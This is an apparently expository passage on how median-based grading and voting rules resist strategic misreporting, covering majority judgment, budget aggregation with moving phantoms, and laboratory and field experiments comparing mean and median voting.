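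Now suppose judge 5 also knows that judge 3 has reported Good. Three reports of Good or lower make a majority, so the median can't be above Good whatever judge 4 does. Among the remaining grades, judge 5 prefers lower ones. Reporting Reject can only lower the result, so it can't hurt him, and it lowers the result by one grade if judge 4 reports Good or better. Yoshimura's general proof uses the same kind of judge, whose favourite and second favourite grades are at opposite ends of the scale.

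Three is also the most that any rule of this sort could achieve. Yoshimura proves an upper limit of n/2, rounded up, for all anonymous and unanimous rules that use only peaks and whose result stays the same when a judge changes his report to match it. When the number of judges is odd, the median is the only generalized median that reaches this limit. A panel of 25 would need 13 known reports.

The table compares four rules for five judges by both measures. The third column shows how many of the 720 rankings would let a judge gain by lying in some situation.

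| Rule | Phantoms | Rankings that allow a profitable lie | Known reports needed for a safe lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0, 0, 5, 5 | 688 | 3 |
| Second highest | 0, 5, 5, 5 | 688 | 2 |
| Good, unless all are on one side | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 512 | 1 |
| Highest grade | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 394 | 1 |

### Why both rankings are right

With the other judges' reports fixed, any rule in the family returns the median of the remaining judge's report and two fixed grades, u and v. He can gain by lying only if his favorite grade lies outside the range from u to v and he prefers another grade in that range to the endpoint nearest his favorite. This was the case for judge 5, with Acceptable and Good as the two grades.

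Yoshimura points out that the median can produce every possible pair, since two colleagues may report u and the other two v. The second-highest rule can do the same when three colleagues report u and one reports v. No rule in the family can produce more pairs, so these two tie as the most manipulable by Arribillaga and Massó's measure.

Because every pair is possible, a judge who knows few reports can't exclude the pairs for which honesty would be the better choice. Under the median, it takes three reports below Excellent to put Excellent out of reach, and until then judge 5 risks losing it by lying. If all the phantoms are at Good, one report is enough. Suppose he knows that judge 2 has reported Acceptable. If he honestly reports Excellent, the result is certain to be Good, because one report is below Good and another is above it. If he reports Reject instead, the result is still Good unless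 everyone else is also below Good, in which case it is a lower grade, which he prefers. That rule has fewer positions where lying helps, but a judge can recognise one much sooner.

The contrast is similar when we count combinations of the judges' preferences instead of individual preferences. One rule keeps a status quo unless every judge agrees on another option. Yoshimura cites a 2007 result by Maus, Peters and Storcken that, if there are more judges than options, no other anonymous rule that uses only peaks and can return every option has fewer combinations in which a judge could gain by lying. Yet a judge may need to know only one other report to lie safely under this rule. If the status quo is Good and judge 5 sees a colleague report Reject, unanimity on Excellent is impossible, so he can report Reject too and at worst get Good, as he would have by telling the truth.

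A third measure applies to judges who know nothing about the other reports and compare only the best and worst possible results of each report they could make. A lie is obvious if its best result is better than honesty's best, or its worst is better than honesty's worst. Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2022), in *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules*, identify the generalized medians that leave no obvious lies when judges may have any preferences. The median is one of them because all six grades remain possible whatever a judge reports, so the best and worst results are always the same.

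The highest-grade rule fails this test. A judge who likes Reject best and Excellent next might end up with anything if he reports Reject, but he is certain of his second favourite if he reports Excellent. (This test is weaker than obvious strategy-proofness, which the median fails.)

Which of these measures suits organisers depends on how much the judges know when they report. If the judges submit sealed grades without conferring, a judge like number 5 will seldom know three of the other four reports, and the median does better on Yoshimura's measure. If they announce their grades in turn, the last judge knows all four and can lie without risk. The median then protects the panel only if his preference is single-peaked.

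Even when grades are sealed, the measure assumes that a judge refuses any risk. Judge 5 might think it very unlikely that two colleagues will report Excellent, and so risk reporting Reject without knowing anyone else's grade.

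## Rankings and linked grades

Many panels grade candidates in order to choose one, as when a piano competition picks a winner or a department fills a single post. A judge on such a panel may not care what final grade candidate A receives as long as it is higher than B's. The median's guarantee doesn't cover this preference, because it applies to each final grade separately.

With two candidates, a judge who only wants A to win should grade A Excellent and B Reject, which can never hurt him under a monotonic rule. If every judge on an odd panel does this for his preferred candidate, the candidate most of them prefer gets a median of Excellent and the other gets Reject. This is equivalent to a majority vote, and the grades give no information about merit.

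With three candidates, a judge who wants to exaggerate has to guess which race will be close. If he ranks them A, B, C, he should give B a high grade when the close race is between B and C, and a low grade when it is between A and B. Gibbard's theorem covers every form of ballot, so no other way of combining grades removes the need to guess unless it leaves the choice to one person or to chance.

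### Majority judgment

Balinski and Laraki rank candidates by their median grades, a method they call *majority judgment*. The candidate with the highest median wins. When the panel has an even number of members, the median is again the lower of the two middle grades.

With only six grades, candidates often share a median. To break a tie, the organisers remove one median grade from each candidate and compare the new medians, repeating this until the medians differ. In the following example, A wins in the third round.

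| Round | A's grades | A's median | B's grades | B's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 3 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4, 4 | 2 | 2, 2, 3, 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 4, 4 | 4 | 2, 3, 5 | 3 |

The mean would put B ahead, by 3.0 to 2.8. Under majority judgment, two candidates tie only if they have exactly the same grades.

The same procedure works for a large electorate. De Swart, in *How to Choose a President, Mayor, Chair*, applies it to a poll of a thousand people before the French presidential election of 2017. Jean-Luc Mélenchon and Emmanuel Macron both had a median of "fairly good". About 36% of the respondents graded Mélenchon above that median and 36% graded him below it, while 32% graded Macron above it and 42% below. When equal numbers of median grades are removed from both candidates, Macron's median changes first, because the 42% who graded him below it are the largest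 of these four groups. His median drops to "acceptable", and Mélenchon finishes ahead.

### Strategy-proofness in ranking

Suppose a judge grades A above B, but the panel's final grades put B above A. Balinski and Laraki call a rule *strategy-proof-in-ranking* if such a judge can neither raise A's final grade nor lower B's. They call it *partially* strategy-proof-in-ranking if the judge can do at most one of these. They prove that no rule that meets their axioms has the full property and that only the order functions have the partial one.

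The median has the partial property because a judge can raise A's median only if his own grade for A is at or below it, and can lower B's median only if his grade for B is at or above it. B's median is higher than A's, so a judge who could do both would have graded B above A, contrary to the assumption.

In the next example judge 3 prefers A, but B wins.

| Judge | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poor | Acceptable |
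| 2 | Acceptable | Good |
| 3 | Acceptable | Poor |
| 4 | Very good | Good |
| 5 | Very good | Excellent |
| Median | Acceptable | Good |

If judge 3 reports Excellent for A, A's median rises to Very good and A wins. He can't also lower B's median, because his grade for B is already below it. Under the mean he could do both. With honest grades, the means are 2.6 for A and 2.8 for B. If he reported Excellent for A and Reject for B, they would change to 3.2 and 2.6.

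Judge 3 has this power because he has a low opinion of both candidates. A judge with a high opinion of both may be able to lower B's final grade. The judge who disagrees with the panel most strongly, grading A above A's median and B below B's median, can't change either final grade.

The theorem covers final grades but not the tie-break. Suppose A's grades are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, and B's are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both medians are 3, and B wins at the last comparison. A judge who gave A one of the 4s and B the 2 can create a tie by raising A's grade to 5. He can also put A ahead by lowering B's grade to 0, since B's median in the second round then falls from 2 to 1. When medians are tied, a judge may therefore gain by exaggerating in both directions, much as he would if the panel added up points.

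### The dispute over elections

Balinski and Laraki propose majority judgment for elections as well as juries. Laslier (2018), in *The strange "Majority Judgment"*, accepts that the median is strategically sound for grading one candidate but argues that its advantages don't carry over to a choice among several candidates.

| Voters | Mark for A | Mark for B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 11 |
| 50 | 9 | 0 |
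| 1 | 9 | 10 |

A's median is 9 and B's is 10, so B wins, although 100 of the 101 voters prefer A, each by nine marks.

According to de Swart, Balinski and Laraki answer complaints of this kind by arguing that majority rule is itself a poor standard. Suppose three of five voters put B one grade above A. The first gives B Very good and A Good, the second gives B Good and A Acceptable, and the third gives B Acceptable and A Poor. The other two give A Excellent and Very good, and give B Poor and Reject. A majority prefers B, but if we sort each candidate's grades from best to worst, A is one grade ahead at every place. Balinski and Laraki say that A's grades *dominate* B's, and majority judgment always ranks a dominating candidate higher.

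Most American voters in 2016 may have preferred the candidate with the lower ratings. In a Pew Research Center poll of 1,787 voters that March, Hillary Clinton's ratings dominated Donald Trump's. Her median was "average" and his was "poor". De Swart repeats Balinski and Laraki's calculation that the same ratings could have come from an electorate in which 53% preferred Trump and 31% preferred Clinton. The calculation shows only that such a majority was possible, because the published ratings don't show how each voter compared the two.

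This reply doesn't justify majority judgment's choice of B in Laslier's example. If we sort each candidate's 101 marks, A is ahead at every position except the middle, which is the only one majority judgment uses. Neither candidate dominates the other, but it is hard to find a reason to elect B.

Majority judgment and majority rule agree when opinion is polarised, meaning that if one voter grades A higher than another does, he doesn't also grade B higher. If an odd number of such voters are ordered from keenest on A to keenest on B, the middle voter's grades are the two medians. Everyone on one side of him shares his preference, so the candidate with the higher median is also the majority's choice. The losing side can't change either median by exaggerating, because its grades for the winner are already no higher than the middle voter's, and its grades for the loser no lower. The two methods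 can disagree when many voters like both candidates or dislike both.

Laslier also reports an example by Warren Smith, a mathematician who campaigns for adding up scores. The example has 100 voters and is modeled on the 2000 presidential election.

| Voters | Gore | Nader | Bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 48 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Median | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Nader wins, although 97 voters prefer Gore to him. Laslier describes this as a spoiler effect, but a spoiler usually loses and changes which of the others wins. Under majority judgment, adding or removing a candidate never changes the order of the rest, provided the voters keep their grades. The example does show that Gore's supporters have a reason to lie, because Gore would have won if they had given Nader 3 instead of 6.

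Another problem is that adding voters who prefer one option can make the group switch to a different one. Laslier adapts an example from Zahid in which nine friends choose between two restaurants. A receives one Excellent, two Very goods, three Quite goods and three Acceptables. B receives two Very goods, two Goods, two Acceptables, one Mediocre and two rejections. A's median is Quite good and B's is Acceptable, so they choose A. Two latecomers then give A Excellent and B Very good. Each median moves up one place in the original order, which leaves A at Quite good but raises B to Good, so the group now chooses B.

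This is a no-show paradox, and it arises even though the median of a single candidate's grades can't move away from what a newcomer wants. The latecomers would also have changed the choice if they had rated both restaurants Excellent. Laslier therefore objects that majority judgment isn't *separable*, meaning that people who are indifferent between two options can affect the choice between them. However, he reports theorems showing that, with at least three options, separability leaves essentially only rules that add up numerical values and, at the extreme, rules that look at the worst-off person. An organiser who adds up values to avoid the restaurant example has to accept the incentive to exaggerate that the median was meant to reduce.

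His broadest objection is that the method finds the half of the population that is easiest to satisfy and ignores the rest. He imagines voters along a line from 0 to 1 who grade candidates by distance, with 49% spread evenly over the left half and 51% over the right. The candidate who beats every other by majority vote stands at about 0.51, but the candidate with the best median grade stands at about 0.75, in the middle of the right half. The example depends on very fine grading, because the median distance to voters is about 0.245 for the candidate at 0.75 and 0.250 for the one at 0.51. On a scale of six grades, the two would usually have the same median, and the tie-break would decide between them.

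Laslier draws a practical warning from *Bucklin voting*, a related method that several American states and cities used between about 1910 and 1930. Voters ranked the candidates. The count began with first choices and added lower ranks one at a time, and the first candidate with the support of half the voters won. Many voters named only one candidate, and as far as Laslier knows, every place that adopted the method later gave it up. He is not sure whether those voters acted strategically or out of habit. If they acted strategically, voters under majority judgment might likewise give everyone but their favourite the lowest grade.

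### When judges report rankings

A panel could collect rankings instead of grades, assuming that each judge wants the final ranking to be as close as possible to his own. The *Kemeny distance*, a standard measure of closeness, is the number of pairs of candidates that two rankings put in opposite orders. The ranking A, B, C, D is at distance 1 from B, A, C, D and at distance 6 from its reverse, D, C, B, A. The *Kemeny rule* returns the ranking with the smallest total distance to the judges' rankings, much as the median minimises total distance on a grade scale. The rule is strategy-proof with up to three candidates and suitable tie-breaking.

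Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, considers rules that are anonymous and that put A above B whenever every judge does. None of them is strategy-proof for five or more candidates and an even number of judges, or for four candidates and a number of judges divisible by four. A computer search established the two smallest cases, five candidates with two judges and four candidates with four judges. Lederer extended these to larger cases by induction, and a proof-checking program verified the theorem.

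The theorem doesn't cover odd panels, but a second one, proved by hand, covers any sufficiently large panel when there are at least four candidates. It shows that no strategy-proof rule can always return the majority's ranking, even when the majority's pairwise preferences form a consistent ranking.

Collecting grades instead of rankings does not avoid this. If a grading rule gave each judge a best ballot for every ranking he might hold, whatever the other judges did, the organisers could collect rankings and fill in those ballots themselves. That procedure would be a strategy-proof ranking rule, and Lederer's theorem would apply to it if it were anonymous and respected unanimous comparisons.

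Lederer also measures how much a judge can gain by lying. The measure counts the pairs of candidates that the combined ranking puts in the judge's true order, and divides the count when he lies by the count when he is honest. With five candidates, the worst-case ratio is somewhere from 5 to 10 for the Kemeny rule, and 3 for a rule that orders the candidates by the worst rank any judge gives them. The ratio has no limit for rules that award points for each rank, because a judge who would match no pairs by being honest can still match some by lying.

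### Several grades at once

Some panels give each candidate several grades, such as one for a wine's aroma and one for its taste. If every combination of grades is possible, taking a separate median for each is strategy-proof for judges whose preferences on each grade are single-peaked and don't depend on the other grades. A judge who misreports his preferred aroma grade can change only the aroma result, and can only move it away from his peak. This argument fails for a judge who mainly wants the two grades to match, since the aroma grade he likes best depends on the taste grade.

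Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, recounts a converse that Border and Jordan proved in 1983. For a broad class of such preferences, every unanimous strategy-proof rule splits into one rule per issue, each with its own phantoms. Jia studies people who want the result as close as possible to their ideal point in straight-line distance. He proves that, with at least three people, the issue-by-issue median has the best worst case for total distance among anonymous strategy-proof rules, never more than about 1.55 times the smallest possible total. A rule that is not anonymous can do better on a small panel. With four people and three or more issues, counting one person's report twice lowers the worst case from at least 1.49 times the smallest possible total to 1.41 times.

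Taking the median on each issue separately can produce a package that is farther from everyone's ideal than another package would be. Suppose there are three people and three issues, and each person's ideal is 1 on a different issue and 0 on the other two. Every median is 0, so the resulting package is at distance 1 from each ideal. Setting all three issues to 1/3 would reduce everyone's distance to about 0.82.

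### Estimates tied by a formula

The problem is harder when some combinations of grades are impossible. Dietrich and List describe three experts who estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which must equal the product of the first two.

| Expert | Productivity (euros) | Workers (millions) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116,000 | 25 | 2,900 |
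| 2 | 87,000 | 39 | 3,393 |
| 3 | 106,000 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 | 2,900 |

Each expert's figures are consistent, but the medians are not. Median productivity times median employment gives 2,756 billion, while median GDP is 2,900 billion. The averages are also inconsistent. Average productivity times average employment gives 3,090 billion, while average GDP is about 3,016 billion.

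The panel could drop the GDP column and multiply the other two medians. That guarantees consistency but gives the experts a reason to lie about employment. Expert 1 thinks GDP is 2,900 billion, but the product is 2,756 billion. If he reports 27 million workers instead of the 25 million he believes, median employment rises to 27 million and the product to 2,862 billion, which is closer to his GDP estimate.

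Dietrich and List prove that this conflict is general. They consider problems in which some combination of values on three or more issues is impossible, although every smaller part of it is possible. For such problems, no rule that accepts every consistent set of estimates and always returns a consistent result can be anonymous, pairwise neutral and non-manipulable. A rule is non-manipulable here if nobody can move the result on any issue towards their own estimate by misreporting.

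This requirement is strong because it counts expert 1's move as manipulation whether or not he minds the worse employment figure. If the experts' errors are independent and each issue meets the conditions of the jury theorem, the inconsistency itself becomes unlikely on large panels, because every median approaches the true value and the true values are consistent. Neither point solves the problem for a panel of three.

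### Splitting a budget

The shares of a budget must add up to 100%. Suppose three voters propose splitting it 50/50/0, 50/0/50 and 0/50/50 among three projects. The median for every project is 50%, so the medians add up to 150%. If each voter instead gives everything to a different project, every median is 0%.

If the medians are scaled to add up to 100%, the rule is no longer strategy-proof. For example, suppose the proposals are 50/20/30, 60/40/0 and 0/40/60. The medians are 50, 40 and 30, which scale to about 41.7, 33.3 and 25. The differences between this result and the first voter's proposal add up to 26.7 points. If he reports 60/10/30 instead, the medians become 60, 40 and 30, which scale to about 46.2, 30.8 and 23.1. The differences from his true proposal then add up to 21.5 points.

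Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, solve the problem with *moving phantoms*. For n voters, the rule adds the same n + 1 phantom votes to each project. The phantoms all start at 0, which makes every median 0, and then move upwards. The medians rise with them, and the rule stops the phantoms when the medians add up to exactly 100%. Organisers choose in advance how the phantoms move relative to one another, and each choice gives a different rule.

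One such rule, the *independent markets* mechanism, keeps the phantoms evenly spaced as they rise. For the three voters who each split the budget between two projects, the phantoms stop at 0, 16.7, 33.3 and 50, and each project gets a third of the budget. Freeman and colleagues work through a less symmetrical example where the phantoms stop at 0, 20, 40 and 60.

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
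|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Voter 2 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Result | 40 | 40 | 20 |

Freeman and colleagues prove that a voter who judges results by their total distance from his ideal can't gain by lying, even though the phantoms' final positions depend on the reports. Their proof splits the effect of a lie into two steps. First, with the phantoms held in place, each project's share either stays the same or moves away from what the voter wants, as under any generalized median. Then the phantoms move until the shares add up to 100% again. This second step can bring the result closer to his ideal, but by no more than the first step took it away.

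For instance, voter 1's ideal is 80 points from the result. If he reports 0/0/100 and the phantoms stay fixed, the shares become 40, 20 and 20, and the distance rises to 100. The phantoms then rise until the result is 50/25/25, which is also 100 points from his ideal, so lying moves the result 20 points further from what he wants.

The proof depends on how voters measure distance. Suppose two voters propose 20/60/20 and 0/50/50. The independent markets mechanism returns 20/50/30. If the first voter reports 30/50/20 instead, it returns 25/50/25. Both results are a total of 20 points from his true proposal, but a voter who minds one 10-point miss more than two 5-point misses prefers the second.

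When each voter proposes giving the whole budget to a single project, the independent markets rule divides the budget in proportion to each project's number of supporters. With two projects, the rule is the same as the linear median. The linear median is the equilibrium outcome when voters' grades are averaged, and independent markets has a similar voting game. Each voter may place up to one credit on every project, and the game divides the budget in proportion to the credits. Its only equilibrium outcome is the one that independent markets gives for honest proposals.

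However, the rule can return a result that everyone would like to change. If two voters propose 80/0/20 and 80/20/0, it returns 60/20/20, although both would prefer 80/10/10. Freeman and colleagues prove that only one moving-phantom rule always avoids this. Its phantoms rise one at a time, and it minimises the voters' total distance from the result. But it isn't proportional, because if 100 voters want everything spent on one project and 99 want everything spent on another, the first project gets it all. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (de Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Brandt and others have since shown that no strategy-proof rule can be both proportional and efficient.

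With two projects, moving-phantom rules are the only strategy-proof rules that are continuous and treat all voters alike and all projects alike. Freeman and colleagues asked whether this also holds for three or more projects, and de Berg and colleagues found that it doesn't. One of their counterexamples runs a particular moving-phantom rule, cuts back any project that receives more than a fixed share, set at half the budget or more, and divides the excess equally among the others. This rule is still strategy-proof, but it overrides the voters when they all want to give one project more than that share. The only counterexample de Berg and colleagues found that respects unanimous proposals is for two voters and three projects.

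They had hoped new rules would come closer to the mean, which gives each voter an equal share of the budget to allocate. They prove instead that every strategy-proof rule with these properties is sometimes far from it. With three projects, the total distance between any such rule's result and the mean is at least two thirds of the budget for some set of proposals. A moving-phantom rule called the ladder never exceeds that distance.

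## Experiments with voters

The proofs show that a judge never does worse under the median by reporting his peak, but not that he will notice this, or that he will be honest when a false report would leave him no worse off. Economists have studied both questions in the laboratory, mostly with students who vote on how to spend a budget. The experimenters assign each participant a peak and pay him more the closer the group's result is to it. They can then compare each vote with the voter's peak, which is impossible with real judges because nobody else knows their peaks.

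### The equilibrium under the mean

Renault and Trannoy showed in 2005 that, under the mean, at most one voter in equilibrium reports a grade between the ends of the scale. A voter who reports such a grade can move the mean in either direction, so he would change his report unless the mean were already at his peak. The mean can't be at the peaks of two voters if those peaks differ.

Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, give the example of five voters who want 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85 on a scale from 0 to 100, where the result is the mean of their reports. If the voter at 85 reports 100 and the others report 0, the mean is 20, so the voter at 65 does better by also reporting 100. That raises the mean to 40, which is the equilibrium because the other three voters want less and already report 0. Every voter misreports, by 5 to 35 points, but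 honest votes would have given almost the same result, 39.

Sometimes the last voter to join would push the mean past his own peak by reporting an extreme grade. If the peaks are 0, 0, 30, 36 and 100, the voter at 30 reports 0 and the voter at 36 reports 80 instead of 100, which makes the mean exactly 36.

Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, calculate how far strategic voting can move the mean of a large group. Voters with peaks above the result report 100 and the rest report 0, so the result equals the percentage of voters whose peaks lie above it. If the result is 70.7, then 70.7% of the voters have peaks above 70.7. The average peak is lowest when those peaks are all just above 70.7 and the rest are at 0, which makes it about 50. When the average peak is 50, strategic voting can therefore move the result up to about 71 or, by symmetry, down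 to about 29, a shift of at most 21 points.

Renault and Trannoy see some evidence of extreme voting in a French training tax on firms. Each firm decides which schools or programmes receive its money, so the overall split is an average of the firms' choices, weighted by the tax they pay. Most firms, especially small ones, give everything to one institution. That fits the equilibrium, although a firm may prefer one school or want to avoid the paperwork of paying several.

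### Voting on one quantity

Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, tested the mean with groups that chose the quantity of a public good. They examined whether participants would vote for their assigned peaks or exaggerate, and what made exaggeration more likely. Renault and Trannoy report that the experiment found no strong misrepresentation, with results between those of honest and strategic voting. Puppe and Rollmann cite the same experiment as support for the prediction that people cast extreme votes when the best vote is easy to find. The two descriptions are compatible if some participants exaggerated as much as they could and others hardly at all.

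Block compared the mean with the median for a single quantity in a 2014 doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. According to Puppe and Rollmann, the participants voted strategically under the mean even when they didn't know one another's peaks. Under the median, many participants who could not improve the result reported falsely, although an honest report would have served them just as well.

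### Dropping the highest and lowest votes

Organisers often use a trimmed mean to discourage exaggeration. Louis and colleagues show that in theory this works only if the organisers drop every vote except the middle one.

Suppose the group in their example drops one vote at each end. If the voters at 5, 15 and 25 report 0 and the other two report 100, the remaining votes are 0, 0 and 100, and the result is 33.3. If the voter at 25 reported honestly, the remaining votes would be 0, 25 and 100, and the result would rise to 41.7, further from his peak. Even the voter at 5 would raise the result, to 35, if he reported honestly, because the rule would drop one of the other two low votes instead of his.

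Any unanimous vote is an ordinary equilibrium under a trimmed mean, so Louis and colleagues look for equilibria in which no group of voters can gain by changing their votes together. They prove that the result is then a generalized median of the true peaks, as it is under the mean. With five voters, dropping the highest and lowest votes moves the phantoms from 20, 40, 60 and 80 to 0, 33.3, 66.7 and 100. More trimming moves the phantoms away from the middle of the scale and the result towards the median peak.

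| Rule | Result of honest votes | Equilibrium result | Total distance from the five peaks | Distance for the worst-off voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 39 | 40 | 145 | 45 |
| One vote dropped at each end | 35 | 33.3 | 138.3 | 51.7 |
| Median | 25 | 25 | 130 | 60 |

The last two columns show that, in equilibrium, more trimming reduces the total distance but leaves the voter at 85 worse off. *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), the published version of the study, shows that in general trimming raises the average payoff and reduces the lowest payoff.

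The experiment at the University of Cyprus involved 135 students, 45 for each rule. In each of 80 rounds, the computer put them in new groups of five and gave each student a peak between 1 and 100. (One median session stopped after 76 rounds.) Students earned 100 points minus the distance between the result and their peak. The screen showed all five peaks, the current votes and the result those votes would produce. Students could change their votes for a little over 20 seconds, until the round ended at a moment they couldn't predict.

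Most votes under the mean and the trimmed mean were at the ends of the scale. The table gives average distances in points.

| | Mean | One vote dropped at each end | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result to equilibrium | 4.6 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| Result to outcome of honest votes | 8.5 | 9.4 | 2.3 |
| Result to median peak | 17.0 | 13.3 | 2.3 |
| Vote to own peak, all voters | 20.3 | 19.5 | 12.5 |
| Vote to own peak, middle voter | 17.0 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
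| Vote to own peak, voters next to the middle | 22.5 | 23.6 | 10.4 |
| Vote to own peak, outermost voters | 18.7 | 16.8 | 18.6 |

Trimming one vote at each end reduced the average misreport by less than a point, which is not statistically significant, but the outermost voters voted about two points closer to their peaks. Under the mean and the trimmed mean, the results were a weighted average of the two predictions, with 77% on the equilibrium and 23% on honest voting. This fits the intermediate results that Renault and Trannoy attribute to Marchese and Montefiori.

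Under the median rule, the final result was close to the theoretical prediction, on average only 2.3 points from the middle voter's peak. The middle voter reported almost honestly, but the outermost voters misreported as much as they did under the mean. They could see that any vote on their own side of the median was equally good for them.

These conditions made good strategies easy to find. Judges who submit sealed grades don't see a running total, and few panels grade together 80 times. Louis and colleagues also chose sets of peaks for which the three rules should give different results, so the gaps between the rules are larger than they would be with random peaks.

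### Three projects and a rescaled median

Puppe and Rollmann used a more complicated setting to study voters who can't affect the result. In October 2015, 120 students in Karlsruhe, in groups of five, divided 100 units of money among three projects. Twelve groups used the mean. The other twelve used the median for each project, multiplied by a common factor so that the three amounts added up to 100. Each group voted with three sets of peaks, with five rounds where participants knew only their own peak and three where they knew everyone's.

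The rescaled median is not strategy-proof, as the earlier budget example showed. In one set of peaks, the first voter wanted 20/20/60. If everyone was honest, the medians were 10, 10 and 60, which rescaled to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. If he instead reported 35/35/30, halving his request for the third project, the medians were 10, 10 and 30, which rescaled to exactly 20/20/60. A second set of peaks also let a voter gain by lying. None of the students who had the chance found the right lie, even when they knew all the peaks.

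In the other two sets, one voter had the median peak for all three projects. The medians then add up to 100 without rescaling, and Puppe and Rollmann prove that honest voting by everyone is an equilibrium. Across the four sets, 18 of the 20 voters vote honestly in the simplest equilibrium.

Nevertheless, only 19% of votes under the rescaled median were exactly honest, compared with 6% under the mean. About 60% were best responses if everyone else was honest, so many participants voted falsely when an honest vote would have been just as good for them. Voters in the middle position were honest 30% of the time and the others 16%. When participants knew all the peaks, these figures rose to 42% and 19%.

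Puppe and Rollmann thought that participants who didn't know the other voters' peaks would be at least as honest as those who did, because honesty is the safe choice for a voter who can't tell whether his vote will matter. Instead, 16% of votes were honest when the peaks were unknown and 24% when they were known, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Some participants wrote in a questionnaire that they had tried to "irritate the others" in the rounds with unknown peaks. Under both rules, honesty became less common as the rounds went on.

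Under the mean, 36% of votes matched the equilibrium exactly and nearly half came within 10% of it. With unknown peaks, the share of honest votes fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth. Participants did worse when the best vote was less obvious. In one set, a voter who wanted a 30/15/55 split should have given everything to the first project, even though he wanted the third to get the most, because the third was already going to receive 60. Only 11% of votes in that set matched the equilibrium, although 28% were the best response to the previous round.

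Puppe and Rollmann chose the peaks so that the simplest equilibrium gave the same result under both rules. Differences in payoffs therefore came from how people voted. Participants earned about 39 cents a round under the rescaled median and 33 under the mean. When the peaks were known, 89% of results under the rescaled median were efficient, compared with 65% under the mean. When the peaks were unknown, the two rules did about equally well.

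The median's bad equilibria, in which everyone reports something that nobody wants, do not seem to have affected the experiment. This supports the view that such equilibria are implausible, although the groups played only eight rounds with each set of peaks and had no inherited customs.

### A vote with real money in Karlsruhe

Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, ran a vote among students who, unlike those in the laboratory, had their own preferences about the projects. In July 2017 they e-mailed 510 students, divided into 30 groups of 17, and asked each group to split a donation of 100 euros between a campus bicycle workshop and a campus garden. Fifteen groups used the mean and fifteen the median. With only two projects, one amount determines the other, so the median needed no rescaling. If the number of votes was even, the median rule averaged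 the two middle ones.

Puppe and Rollmann expected more people to vote under the mean than under the median. With k voters, each can move the mean by up to 100/k euros whatever the others do, while a vote under the median may change nothing. They thought people who dislike uncertainty would prefer the certain influence.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 29.0% | 25.9% |
| Average number of voters per group | 4.9 | 4.4 |
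| Average change in the result from one vote | 4.48 euros | 7.90 euros |
| Voters who said they had misreported | 5 of 74 | 6 of 66 |

The difference in turnout was not significant. The margin of error allows for turnout from about 4 points lower to 11 points higher under the mean, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The voters also misjudged their influence. On average they expected nearly nine people in their group to vote, about twice the real number. This should have made them underestimate the effect of their own votes, but most overestimated it.

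Voters also showed little sign of exaggerating under the mean. If they had been strategic, the votes under the mean should have been more spread out than those under the median, but the spread was about the same. Only five of the 74 voters under the mean said they had not voted for the split they preferred. One of them wanted 85 euros for the workshop, expected a result of 51, and voted for 100. Some voters may not have been candid in the questionnaire, and the researchers could not check, because they had not assigned the voters' preferred splits.

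Puppe and Rollmann contrast this with the laboratory, where participants exaggerated under the mean even with little information. One possible reason is that students felt less free to misstate a real opinion than to depart from an assigned number. The field vote also took place only once, without practice or feedback, and no voter's own earnings depended on the result. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

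### When voting has a cost

The Karlsruhe voters had to spend a few minutes reading an e-mail and filling in a form. In theory, even that little effort can keep judges from joining a panel that uses a strategy-proof rule. Müller (2022), in *Strategy-Proofness and Participation in Collective Decisions*, considers the order functions and lets the organisers choose a different place in the order for each number of participants. Müller proves that if taking part is any burden, however small, and the judges all have different peaks, exactly one judge takes part in equilibrium.

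Suppose five judges have peaks at Poor, Acceptable, Good, Very good and Excellent, and the panel uses the median, taking the lower middle grade when the number of judges is even. The result is Good. If judge 1 stays home, the result is still Good, so he avoids the effort of attending. Judges 5, 2 and 4 can then leave in turn without changing the result, and judge 3 decides alone. But judge 1 can now come back and change the result to Poor, the lower of the two grades. Judge 3 then gets Poor whether he stays or not, so he leaves. No other single judge can change the result by joining judge 1, so the panel is left with only the judge at the bottom of the scale.

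No larger panel is stable, because some judge can always avoid the cost of taking part without getting a worse result. Suppose the rule returns the kth highest grade with n judges and the jth highest with n − 1. If j is at least k, the judge with the lowest peak can leave, because the result stays the same or moves down towards him. If j is less than k, the judge with the highest peak can leave. Without his grade, every other grade moves up one place in the order, so the result stays the same or moves up towards him.

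Müller states that the remaining judge is always the one with the lowest or highest peak. This requires the cost to be small enough that the judge would rather take part than accept somebody else's result. If the cost is larger, judge 3 may be able to decide alone because judge 1 doesn't think the change from Good to Poor is worth the trip.

*Strategy-proofness implies minimal participation under single-peakedness* (Müller and Puppe, 2023) gives the published version of the theorem. The theorem can fail for rules that are not order functions. Suppose the organisers add a phantom vote at Good whenever the number of judges is even, and four judges have peaks at Poor, Acceptable, Very good and Excellent. The result is Good. If judge 1 stays away, the median of the other three is Very good, which is worse for him. Each of the other judges would also move the result away from his peak by leaving,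 so all four take part if the cost of taking part is low enough. Müller shows that rules that use chance can also avoid the problem.

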